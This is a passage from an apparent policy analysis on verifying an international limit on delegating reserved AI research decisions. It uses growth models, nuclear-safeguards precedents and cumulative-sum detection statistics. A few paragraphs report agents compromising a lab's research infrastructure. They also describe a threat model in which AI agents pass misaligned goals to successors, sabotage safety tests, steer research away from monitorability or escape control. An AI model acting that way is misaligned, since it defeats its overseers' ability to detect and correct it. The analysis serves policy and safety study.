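One source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increases may not be due entirely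 to better agents. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers a hypothetical question that comes closer to measuring a speed-up than a success rate does. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If a team of 60 people with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by 100/60, or about 1.7. Research as a whole may speed up by less, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. The same researchers would have given up only 30 percent of their computing power to keep the agents.

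METR's assessment of Anthropic covers research progress as a whole. Its central estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), uses these estimates to derive a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI.

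Lifland and colleagues also considered that the speed-up might have been only 1.2 times in May 2026. If both figures are right, the extra pace rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a growth rate of about 2.5 a year. Using that rate instead of 1 in the accelerating pattern would shorten the time to significance from 12.5 months to about eight. But two points aren't enough to establish a curve, particularly when one is an assumption and the other depends on a guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

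There is also a decent case that the doubling had little to do with AI doing research. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar doubling in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. The usual explanation for that doubling is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may have had the same one-time improvement a year later. If so, each company sped up once, and the pace of the leading models did not double twice.

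The research group Epoch AI tested several growth curves, including a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply, on four measures of AI capability. On three of the four, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. This counts against continuous acceleration in these data and fits the idea that a new training method made progress faster.

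One of Epoch AI's measures is the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A straight line on that measure means that task length is growing exponentially, so it doesn't show that progress is steady in the sense used above. If task length is the capability that matters, a fixed improvement in slope produces a compounding lead. Part of the disagreement over which pattern is realistic therefore depends on the choice of scale.

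Pretraining loss shows the sharpest break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyzes 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. Log perplexity, a standard measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This is weaker support for acceleration than it seems when taken alone, because the fit consists of two straight segments. It can show that the pace changed in February, but not that the pace has kept rising since. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March and released the accumulated progress at once. This explanation may be wrong, but it accounts for the timing without any feedback from AI. It is also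 unclear how much the break matters for what models can do, since it does not appear in two broader capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

These figures describe AI's effect on research in general. Under such an agreement, the honest state would also use AI for everything the limit allows, so both sides would get most of the speed-up. The cheater's advantage would come only from delegating reserved decisions, and companies have so far delegated few of those. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents produced.

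### Human decisions as the bottleneck

That part could still be large, because a delegation limit deliberately leaves people in charge of the slowest steps. Pistillo and colleagues, who described the handoff of AI research to agents, expect each further step of delegation to yield a larger speed-up than the last. They reason from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, that the remaining human steps take up more of the total time as the automated parts get faster. They cite a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

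The same violation gives a cheater a larger advantage once AI has sped up the rest of the work. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 10 of which go to decisions reserved for humans. A cheating state hands half of those decisions to AI, which makes them ten times as fast. The project now takes 95.5 days, so the cheater works about 5 percent faster. Now suppose that AI has lawfully made all the other work ten times as fast as well. An honest state needs 10 + 9 = 19 days and the cheater needs 5 + 0.5 + 9 = 14.5, so the cheater works 31 percent faster.

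The same hidden delegation becomes more valuable as lawful automation advances on both sides, so growth can accelerate without AI improving itself. But even if all the other work took no time, the honest state would need 10 days and the cheater 5.5, so this violation could never make the cheater more than 82 percent faster.

Other bottlenecks lower the limit considerably. If 30 of the original 100 days go to experiments that can't be sped up because they are limited by chip speed, the honest state needs 46 days and the cheater 41.5, and the gain drops from 31 percent to 11 percent. In its September report, OpenAI made the general point that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may constrain progress more as other obstacles shrink. Human help also remained important for harder work. Over the preceding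 six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, Mowshowitz reports, observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is fairly strong evidence, given how much METR was able to see, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

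*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives two reasons to expect slower effects. The first, which concerns research, is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The paper reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents had produced. Reserved decisions, such as whether to scale up an experiment, are mostly open-ended. If AI makes these decisions less well than people do, delegating them saves time but wastes computing power, and the extra rate in the example might be close to zero.

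Their other reason is that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. The same is probably true of armed forces. A state with better AI still has to build it into equipment, test it and retrain its officers, which could add years before a research lead becomes a military one. I give this less weight for AI that works mainly through software, such as a system for attacking computer networks, because there is less to build. A state could also save up its research lead while openly doing the slow organizational work, since the agreement restricts only who makes certain decisions.

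The speed-up looks real on present evidence, but the claim that it keeps growing rests on less than a year of data, which has several competing explanations. Compounding growth is a reasonable central estimate. Underestimating growth is the more serious mistake, however, because a government that plans for compounding growth and meets accelerating growth has about nine months less than it expected. Unless it has good reason to think that computing power or poor judgment by AI will hold the cheater back, it should assume that the cheater's advantage will become significant in 12.5 months. How much of that time is available for detection depends on how long a response takes.

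### Speed in military command

In military command, the cheater may gain only speed in a crisis. If a unit takes 20 minutes to spot a target, decide and strike, and human approval takes 8 of them, removing the approval cuts the cycle to 12 minutes. The advantage doesn't compound over years of cheating and can't exceed 8 minutes, because the rest of the time goes to sensors, communications and flight.

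The growth patterns therefore don't fit this case, because the cheater can install the system, train with a person approving every strike, and remove the person on the day fighting starts. The time to significance, measured from the first actual breach, is then close to zero. START's negotiators faced a related problem with the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile. Thielmann notes that the treaty counted it as carrying ten warheads, although it could technically lift nearly four times as many. The negotiators dealt with this partly by limiting the missiles' total lifting capacity, so that the Soviet Union had less unused capacity for a sudden breakout.

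How much eight minutes matter depends on what the other side has to do in that time. They matter very little for submarines at sea, which, as Miller argued in 2010, survive whether the attacker decides quickly or slowly. For an air defense battery or a drone unit, eight minutes could decide the engagement. A threshold for military delegation should therefore be a length of time, set separately for each kind of force. A government could estimate it through exercises, without forecasting AI progress.

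### What delegation costs the cheater

The calculations so far include only the cheater's gains. Delegation also causes errors, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the harm they do. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

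The loss was smaller than a complete two-week stoppage would have caused, because some research continued. When OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers made up for about 85 percent of the decline by moving computing power to other models.

Errors and repairs slow a cheater down, but how much this helps the other state depends on how the advantage grows. Suppose they reduce the cheater's gain by 4 percentage points a year. The time to significance rises from 24 months to 40 under steady growth, and from 22 to about 36 under compounding growth. Under accelerating growth, it rises only from 12.5 months to a little over 14. Errors would offer much protection in that case only if they grew along with the advantage.

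Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents whose goals differ from their developers' might pass those goals on to the more capable systems they help build. Such agents could also sabotage the tests meant to expose them, or steer research toward designs that are harder for people to monitor. Secrecy would make this worse, since a state that hides its delegation from inspectors must also limit how many of its own people can review it.

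The honest state can't count on these dangers to deter cheating, because a cheating government may not know about them. If AI agents have sabotaged its safety tests, it will underestimate the danger and delegate more than its own interests justify. A serious accident in the cheater's laboratories also doesn't necessarily help the honest state, because an AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm both countries. The honest state therefore has a reason to detect the violation even if the violation would never have produced a usable lead.

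## Setting the time allowed for detection and response

An alarm in the twelfth month of cheating would come before the cheater's lead became significant under any of the three growth patterns. Under accelerating growth, however, the honest state would have only about two weeks to check the alarm, agree on a response and carry it out, which would not be enough time.

### The time budget

After an alarm, analysts have to confirm that it isn't a mistake, political leaders have to decide what to do, and the response needs time to work. Let *D* be the detection delay, *C* the time for confirmation, *P* the time for the political decision, *R* the time before the response takes effect, and *T* the time to significance. Verification is timely only if

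*D* + *C* + *P* + *R* ≤ *T*.

The deadline for detection is therefore *T* − (*C* + *P* + *R*). In the example of the two states, suppose the honest state needs three months to confirm the violation and decide, and its response takes another six months to work. Like the growth rates, these figures are illustrative.

| | Steady | Compounding | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to significance (months) | 24 | 22 | 12.5 |
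| Confirmation and decision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Response takes effect | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left for detection | 15 | 13 | 3.5 |
| Cheater's lead at that deadline | 12.5% | 11% | 3.4% |

In the accelerating case, the lead of the cheater's models is still too small to measure reliably at the deadline, so inspectors have to find the delegation itself. Monthly inspections give them three chances to do it.

Slow deliberation also reduces the time inspectors have. If confirmation and decision took six months instead of three, inspectors would still have ten months under compounding growth but only about two weeks under accelerating growth.

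Three months may be optimistic. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a repost of a 2015 op-ed by former CIA director Michael Hayden and two co-authors, says that after a sign of Iranian cheating, several intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the national nuclear laboratories would all want to examine the data. It could take months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to present a case to the president. Two extra suspicious approvals a month would probably take longer to interpret than physical evidence about uranium.

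### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, has used numerical deadlines for detection since the late 1970s. The agency starts from a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It then estimates the *conversion time*, how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. A *timeliness goal* sets how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

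| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

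The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's current safeguards glossary, issued in 2022. The timeliness goals come from a report to the agency's board (IAEA, 2014) and no longer appear in the glossary. The glossary instead describes performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. The IAEA has since told its member states that it derives the frequency of inspections from such targets.

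Under the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the time allowed for detection should roughly equal the conversion time. In the time budget, this sets *D* equal to *T* and leaves nothing for *C*, *P* and *R*. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, criticized the deadlines for this reason in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). He found the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal reasonable, because he estimated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the detection goal for metal is one month, so the alarm could come about three weeks after a bomb's metal parts were finished. He also argued that even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff and board to get a report to the UN Security Council.

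The agency has a partial defense, because its conversion times assume that the state has already built every facility, tested every process and assembled the weapon's non-nuclear parts, and many states would need longer. The experts who proposed the numbers in 1977 also offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. But the agency sometimes missed even these goals. In 2000 it fully met the timeliness goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at 85 percent of the facilities concerned, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank.

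Cochran's second objection is the more serious one for a delegation limit. If the material can be made into a weapon in ten days, more frequent inspections cannot provide enough time for diplomacy. The parties have to lengthen the conversion time by keeping material out of the forms that can be converted fastest.

### The year of warning in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did something similar by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. American officials defended it with a figure for *breakout time*, which Secretary of State John Kerry defined in The Iran Primer's *Kerry Explains the Deal at CFR* as the time Iran would need to obtain enough fissile material for one bomb. He noted that designing and making the bomb would take much longer. In an article covered by JTA's *Moniz Iran deal affords one year buffer to prevent nuclear breakout* (2015), Energy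 Secretary Ernest Moniz wrote that the deal would extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years. Kerry thought two months was already more than the United States needed and described the additional time as a cushion.

The critics mostly accepted the centrifuge calculations but objected to what they left out. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, pointed out that the United States would have the full year only if it noticed when Iran began to "sneak out, creep out or break out". That is a fair assumption for a sudden breakout, since expelling the inspectors would itself alert the United States. But a state that creeps out uses up part of the year before anyone notices.

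FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the estimate assumed Iran would start no additional centrifuges for a year after expelling inspectors. The White House proposed to disconnect the surplus machines rather than destroy them, so Iran might have reconnected some.

The time budget for delegation has the same weakness, because it assumes the cheater keeps the same pace after being caught. Suppose the cheater learns of the accusation once the honest state has made its decision, stops hiding its cheating, and doubles its extra growth rate while the response takes effect. Six months at the doubled rate add as much to the lead as twelve months at the old one. Under compounding growth, this leaves 22 − 3 − 12 = 7 months for detection instead of 13. Under accelerating growth, no time is left, because the cheater would be more than 20 percent ahead before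 the response worked even if inspectors raised the alarm on the first day of the violation.

Breakout time also changes with technology. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that advanced centrifuges could shrink it almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the Iran nuclear deal. A deadline for detecting delegation would probably have to change much more often, because the same hidden delegation becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the rest of research.

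### What a delegation limit can borrow

Some of the nuclear method applies well to delegation limits. The IAEA plans for a state that has everything ready, which supports planning for 12.5 months rather than 22. It also sets tighter deadlines for material that is closer to being usable in a weapon. The parties to a delegation limit could likewise set tighter deadlines for more consequential reserved decisions, for example by inspecting approvals of large training runs every week and less consequential decisions every few months.

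The significant quantity used for nuclear material, 8 kilograms for plutonium, has no real counterpart for hidden delegation. Physics sets the minimum mass of plutonium a bomb needs, whatever the parties believe. The 20 percent threshold in the example is a judgment about what the honest state could survive, expressed in a unit that the two states had to invent.

Cochran and his colleagues argued that even the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are physical measures, were about eight times too high. A disagreement of that size over what lead in delegation is dangerous would make the time budget unworkable. If a lead of 2.5 percent were already dangerous, the cheater would reach it in three months under compounding growth, while the honest state would still need nine months after the alarm to decide and respond.

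The timeliness goals also apply to *abrupt diversion*, the removal of a significant quantity in one action, whereas hidden delegation resembles what the IAEA calls *protracted diversion*, a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity. To detect protracted diversion, the agency checks whether all the material is accounted for over a longer period, and this check has a margin of error. Cochran gave the example of a small plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 percent, or around 800 kilograms, is plutonium. An accounting discrepancy of 0.5 to 1 percent is 4 to 8 kilograms, or half to one significant quantity. Slow theft within that discrepancy can go undetected even though inspectors can weigh the material, which they cannot do with reserved decisions.

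### Fred Iklé's question

Nine months is enough only if the honest state responds and the response helps. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined both problems in *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) sets out his argument at length.

Iklé observed that governments were putting nearly all their effort into detecting violations. He argued that a violator that expects detection may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would affect a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured state might hesitate to impose them if doing so threatened policies it cared about more.

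Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. *Restorative* measures aim to return the injured state to the position it would have had without the agreement. If the violator expects nothing worse, cheating looks safe, because the violator gains if it isn't caught and otherwise ends up where it would have been without the agreement. Iklé summarized the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". *Punitive* measures use new military spending to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. They require what he called a double sacrifice, since the injured state has to pay for more weapons and accept the risk of a sharper arms race.

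According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts critical of arms control later thought that the United States would detect Soviet violations but fail to respond, because it lacked either the military capability or the political will. On this view, better monitoring would not have made the treaties effective. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained in the Reagan years that quarrels over legal and technical trivia were distracting attention from the state of the American military after two decades of arms control.

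History gives the complaint considerable support. According to Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, no treaty party took enforcement action when Nazi Germany remilitarized the Rhineland in 1936. Air Force Magazine's *Russia Cheats* (2016) lists only one substantive American response to Russian or Soviet violations, the Reagan administration's 1986 decision to stop observing the SALT limits.

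This count leaves out diplomacy that worked slowly. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Cheating Is Not New* points out that Moscow eventually returned to compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, and in 1989, under pressure, the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it. The United States could wait six years because the radar was unfinished and gave the Soviet Union no growing advantage. If the cheating had involved compounding delegation, it would have passed the significance threshold more than four years before that agreement.

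Much of the work on verifying AI agreements covers detection but leaves aside the response to violations, which is the hardest part of the adequacy test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expressly focuses on verification rather than enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers technical controls on AI chips but not the institutions that would penalize violations. Both are reasonable limits on a study's scope.

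### Matching the cheater or leaving the agreement

A framework for case studies by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) includes several possible responses to a violation, such as diplomatic pressure, a revised agreement, a retaliatory breach of another limit, sanctions, military measures and doing nothing. Many of these could stop or punish a violation, but adequate verification requires a response that offsets the advantage gained, which is harder.

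Matching the cheater's delegation stops the lead from growing but does not reduce it. An honest state that acts in time might therefore hold the lead at 19 percent, just below the 20 percent threshold. The next violation would then start from 19 percent, and with compounding growth the cheater would need only one more month to reach 20.

Matching leaves the cheater better off than the restoration Iklé complained about. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the RAND memorandum that preceded his article, defines restoration as recreating the situation that would have existed without an agreement. Without a delegation limit, both states would have delegated from the start and neither would be ahead. If the honest state only matches the cheater's delegation, the cheater keeps everything it gained while the honest state was complying.

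To restore parity, the cheater would have to return to the limit while the honest state exceeded it. If delegation helped the honest state as much as it had helped the cheater, undoing a 20 percent lead under compounding growth would take another 22 months. The cheater would have to accept this, and the honest state would have to trust inspectors to catch a second violation after they had taken a year to catch the first.

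Suspending the agreement lets both states delegate as much as they like, and the cheater has more practice and no longer has to hide. Whether this helps the honest state depends on who would win an open race. A state with far more computing power might overtake a cheater that was 20 percent ahead, so its threat to suspend is credible. A weaker state would only make its position worse by suspending.

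### Sanctions and rollback

Sanctions are more promising if they slow the cheater's research. Suppose both states' capabilities normally grow by 50 percent a year, and the cheater has stopped its hidden delegation but is still 20 percent ahead. To close the gap in a year, sanctions would have to cut the cheater's growth from 50 to 25 percent, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. That is a lot to expect from any embargo. Cutting off new AI chips might eventually do it, but the chips already installed would keep working.

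Some evidence suggests that sanctions can change a government's behavior. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, considered sanctions instrumental in getting the decisions Washington wanted. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Enforcement is even harder against great powers. Acton (2010) conceded that his earlier work on abolishing nuclear weapons had paid too little attention to enforcing a ban against a country such as the United States or Russia. A delegation limit between the United States and China would have this problem from the start, because each has a large economy and can retaliate.

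The remaining option is to demand *rollback*, the reversal of what the violation produced. Rollback was possible at Krasnoyarsk because the violation was a building, which the Soviet Union could tear down while others watched. A state can also ship enriched uranium abroad or dilute it. A state that cheated by delegating decisions to AI can quickly put people back in charge, but this ends the violation without reversing its results.

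Suppose hidden delegation helped a laboratory find a better training method in ten months, and the laboratory then spent two months training a model with it. If the honest state forces it to delete the model, it can train another in two months, because its researchers still know the method and which alternatives failed. Inspectors can watch someone delete a file, but they can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Some of the gain will also have passed into lawful work, such as software and later models that people approved properly, and nobody could say how much of that work the cheater should destroy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a related point about secret training runs, saying that detection provides "information, not a warning" if it comes only after a model has been trained and copied.

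Nuclear rollback does not erase knowledge either. Iranian engineers still knew how to build centrifuges, but they could not make a bomb without fissile material. The closest physical bottleneck for AI is computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which AI chips sit in monitored facilities and inspectors can verify that the chips are switched off. The parties to such a regime could require a violator to shut down part of its computing power until the other side caught up. This would not erase what the cheater had learned, but it could cancel the advantage. However, it would require a great power's consent and far more intrusive inspection than a delegation limit alone.

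The lead might also shrink without any response. Researchers change jobs, papers and products reveal methods, and spies steal them. A 20 percent lead in the example is about five and a half months, so if the cheater's discoveries reliably leaked within three months, the lead might never become significant. This is a reasonable hope where research is fairly open, but a government running a secret violation has more reason than usual to prevent leaks. The honest state would be unwise to rely on leaks when setting its deadline.

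### Preparing the response in advance

Because the lead is so hard to take back, the honest state gains most by responding before the lead grows. It could keep AI systems tested and staff trained so that matching the cheater takes two months rather than six. Under accelerating growth, this would extend the time for detection from 3.5 months to 7.5. But a state ready to delegate its reserved decisions at short notice is also ready to cheat, and its rival can't easily tell whether it is preparing to respond or to cheat.

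Agreeing on consequences beforehand could shorten the political decision, but only after a government has decided to start the procedure. Daley proposes a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated penalties such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. The Iran deal had a similar clause, "snapback", which let a participant start a 30-day process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, but Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until August 2025. The clause then worked roughly as written.

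For military command, the time to significance is close to zero, so the other side cannot respond in time and must rely entirely on preparation. Whether or not anyone detects the change, it needs forces that could already survive an opponent that reacts eight minutes faster.

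## Detecting a slow drift

The honest state has 13 months to detect hidden delegation if the cheater's lead compounds and 3.5 months if it accelerates. The evidence comes in slowly, because a monthly sample of 200 reserved decisions contains about four suspicious records if the state complies and six if it cheats, and chance alone moves the count by about two. (These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.)

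### Judging each month alone

The simplest rule treats every month as a separate test and raises an alarm when the count is unusually high. The *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often rare and independent events occur, gives the odds. If the average count is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* cases is

*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

Suppose inspectors raise an alarm at ten or more cases. Adding up the chances of 10, 11, 12 and so on gives 0.8 percent a month for an honest state and 8.4 percent for a cheating one. Over a year, the chance of at least one alarm is

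1 − (1 − 0.084)^12 = 65 percent for the cheater, and 1 − (1 − 0.008)^12 = 9 percent for the honest state.

Even 65 percent is too generous, because it assumes that the cheater doesn't react to the rule. A cheating state can review its own records and delegate a little less whenever they start to look bad. If it could control exactly how many suspicious records turned up in each monthly sample, it could leave nine every time, or 108 a year compared with an honest state's 48, and never set off an alarm. It can't be that exact, because it doesn't know which files the inspectors will draw.

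Lowering the alarm level doesn't solve this. An alarm at seven or more cases would have a 39 percent chance of catching the cheater in any month, but it would also go off in 11 percent of honest months, or about once every nine months. The rule's fault is that it judges each month separately, so it treats eight cases in one month the same as eight cases in each of six successive months. The first is weak evidence of cheating, but the second is very unlikely if the state is honest.

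### Slow theft from a plutonium plant

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with protracted diversion, because each small removal leaves a much smaller gap in the accounts than an abrupt diversion would.

A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder can't count it piece by piece. The operator keeps a running account, periodically measures everything in the plant, and calculates the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

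MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA expects this figure to differ from zero at such plants even when nobody steals anything, because every measurement is slightly off and some material stays in pipes and filters after a shutdown, where it is hard to measure. The agency's glossary therefore lists "diversion into MUF" as one way to conceal a theft, in which the thief takes amounts small enough to pass for measurement error.

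A large theft can go undetected in a plant's yearly material balance. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and whose yearly balance has a standard error of 0.3 percent, or 24 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, they have to set the alarm at 1.65 standard errors. For a theft to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm, it must exceed that level by another 1.65 standard errors, for a total of 3.3 × 24 = 79 kilograms, or nearly ten significant quantities. (The paper gives 92 kilograms, but its own factors multiply to 79.) Even the 0.3 percent error is fairly optimistic, since the IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, which would raise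 the detectable theft to 264 kilograms.

Methods based on counting have the same problem. Reactors emit particles called antineutrinos at a rate that depends on the fuel inside. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution Over the Course of a Reactor Cycle* (2010) describes a test that compares the count over time with the count expected from normal operation. It can detect a net loss of 73 kilograms of plutonium in 90 days with 95 percent probability, at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The IAEA's goal for that period is 8 kilograms, about a ninth of that amount, so the test cannot meet the goal alone. The paper proposes using it alongside existing safeguards.

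A thief can further reduce the chance of detection just by choosing when to steal. Burr and colleagues consider a theft of 3.3 standard errors, which a yearly test would detect 95 percent of the time if it all fell in one accounting year. They spread it evenly over months 7 to 18, so half falls in each year. Each year's loss then equals the alarm level, and each yearly test has an even chance of missing it. Both tests miss with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of detecting the same total theft falls from 95 to 75 percent.

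### Cumulative sums and Page's test

The obvious remedy is to add up the discrepancies over several accounting periods, which gives the *cumulative MUF*. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but repeated thefts add up. Burr and colleagues say that this works well when the theft begins in the first period and continues at the same rate. It works less well when the theft begins later, because the sum already includes the accumulated error from the earlier periods without theft. Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011) note in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* that this makes a theft late in a run less likely to be detected than an early one.

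*Page's test* deals with the unknown starting date by letting the sum forget. In each period the inspectors calculate

*P* = max(0, previous *P* + *y* − *k*),

where *y* is the new discrepancy, measured in standard errors and adjusted for its correlation with earlier ones, and *k* is an allowance for chance, commonly 0.5. They raise an alarm when *P* passes a chosen level. The allowance pulls the sum down in ordinary periods, and the floor at zero stops it from going negative. Without that floor, a state with several honest years behind it would have built up a large credit, and could steal for a long time before using it up.

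In the Los Alamos calculations, Page's test detects the theft spread over months 7 to 18 with a probability of about 79 percent, compared with 75 percent for the yearly tests, with both giving about one false alarm in 20 years. If the whole theft falls in a single period, the probabilities are 99 and 95 percent, respectively. Combining Page's test with a yearly test raises the probability of detecting the slow theft to 88 percent. A moving 12-month total reaches 95 percent, but only by assuming inspectors know the theft will last exactly 12 months. Burr and colleagues conclude that no single test is best against every schedule and that protracted theft is harder to detect than abrupt theft whichever test inspectors use.

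Simulations at Sandia National Laboratories had more encouraging results. In one, a thief removed 8 kilograms of plutonium from a tank over 300 hours, and Page's test raised an alarm after about 25 hours, when roughly two-thirds of a kilogram was gone. The test also detected a much slower removal, 0.1 percent of the solution in another tank over 1,600 hours. But Cipiti and colleagues changed the test's settings for the second tank and ran the test only in areas where they had programmed a theft. An inspector has to choose the settings without knowing where the theft is.

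*Near-real-time accounting* shortens the accounting period. The operator keeps detailed records of every item and gives the IAEA access to them almost immediately, so inspectors can draw up a balance every week or day instead of once a year. They usually have to estimate part of the balance. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, the plutonium concentration could not be measured often enough for a full weekly balance, so the roughly daily balances used concentrations inferred from the density of the solution.

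Frequent balances detect an abrupt theft sooner and make an alarm easier to investigate, but on their own they don't help against a slow one. According to Burr and colleagues, less frequent balances have a better chance of detecting a protracted loss, because a daily test has to distinguish each day's small loss from the noise, and inspectors who run hundreds of tests a year must set each alarm level higher to avoid constant false alarms. Near-real-time accounting is therefore useful against slow theft only if inspectors also add up the results.

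### Adding up the suspicious cases

The same holds for reserved decisions. If inspectors look only at the total for the year, they expect 48 suspicious cases from the honest state and 72 from the cheater. If they raise an alarm at 65 or more, they catch the cheater about 81 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about an honest state in about 1 percent of years. This yearly test catches more cheaters than 12 monthly tests of the same 2,400 files, with far fewer false alarms.

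The cheater's extra cases grow faster than the random variation in an honest count. The extra cases rise twelvefold, from 2 in a month to 24 in a year. The typical random variation grows only with the square root of the total count, so it rises from 2 to about 7.

A yearly total is vulnerable to the schedule that Burr and colleagues describe. Suppose the cheating begins in July and the inspectors total the cases for each calendar year. The first total covers six honest months and six dishonest ones, so it averages 60 cases and has only a 28 percent chance of reaching 65. The next total comes 18 months after the cheating began, which is five months too late even under compounding growth.

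Page's test avoids fixed years. For monthly counts, the right allowance follows from comparing how likely a count of *x* is under each hypothesis. The ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is

(6/4)^*x* × e^(−2),

which equals 1 when *x* = 2/ln(1.5) = 4.93. A count above 4.93 is evidence of cheating and a count below it is evidence of honesty, so the running sum is

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + cases − 4.93).

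*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) points out that a cumulative sum of this kind gives the shortest expected detection delay in the worst case if the inspectors know both distributions completely. They do here because the example gives the averages, four and six, but real inspectors would have to estimate both.

In the following invented series, the state complies for three months and begins to cheat in the fourth. Inspectors raise an alarm when *S* reaches 7.

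| Month | State's conduct | Suspicious cases | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Complies | 5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Complies | 2 | 0 |
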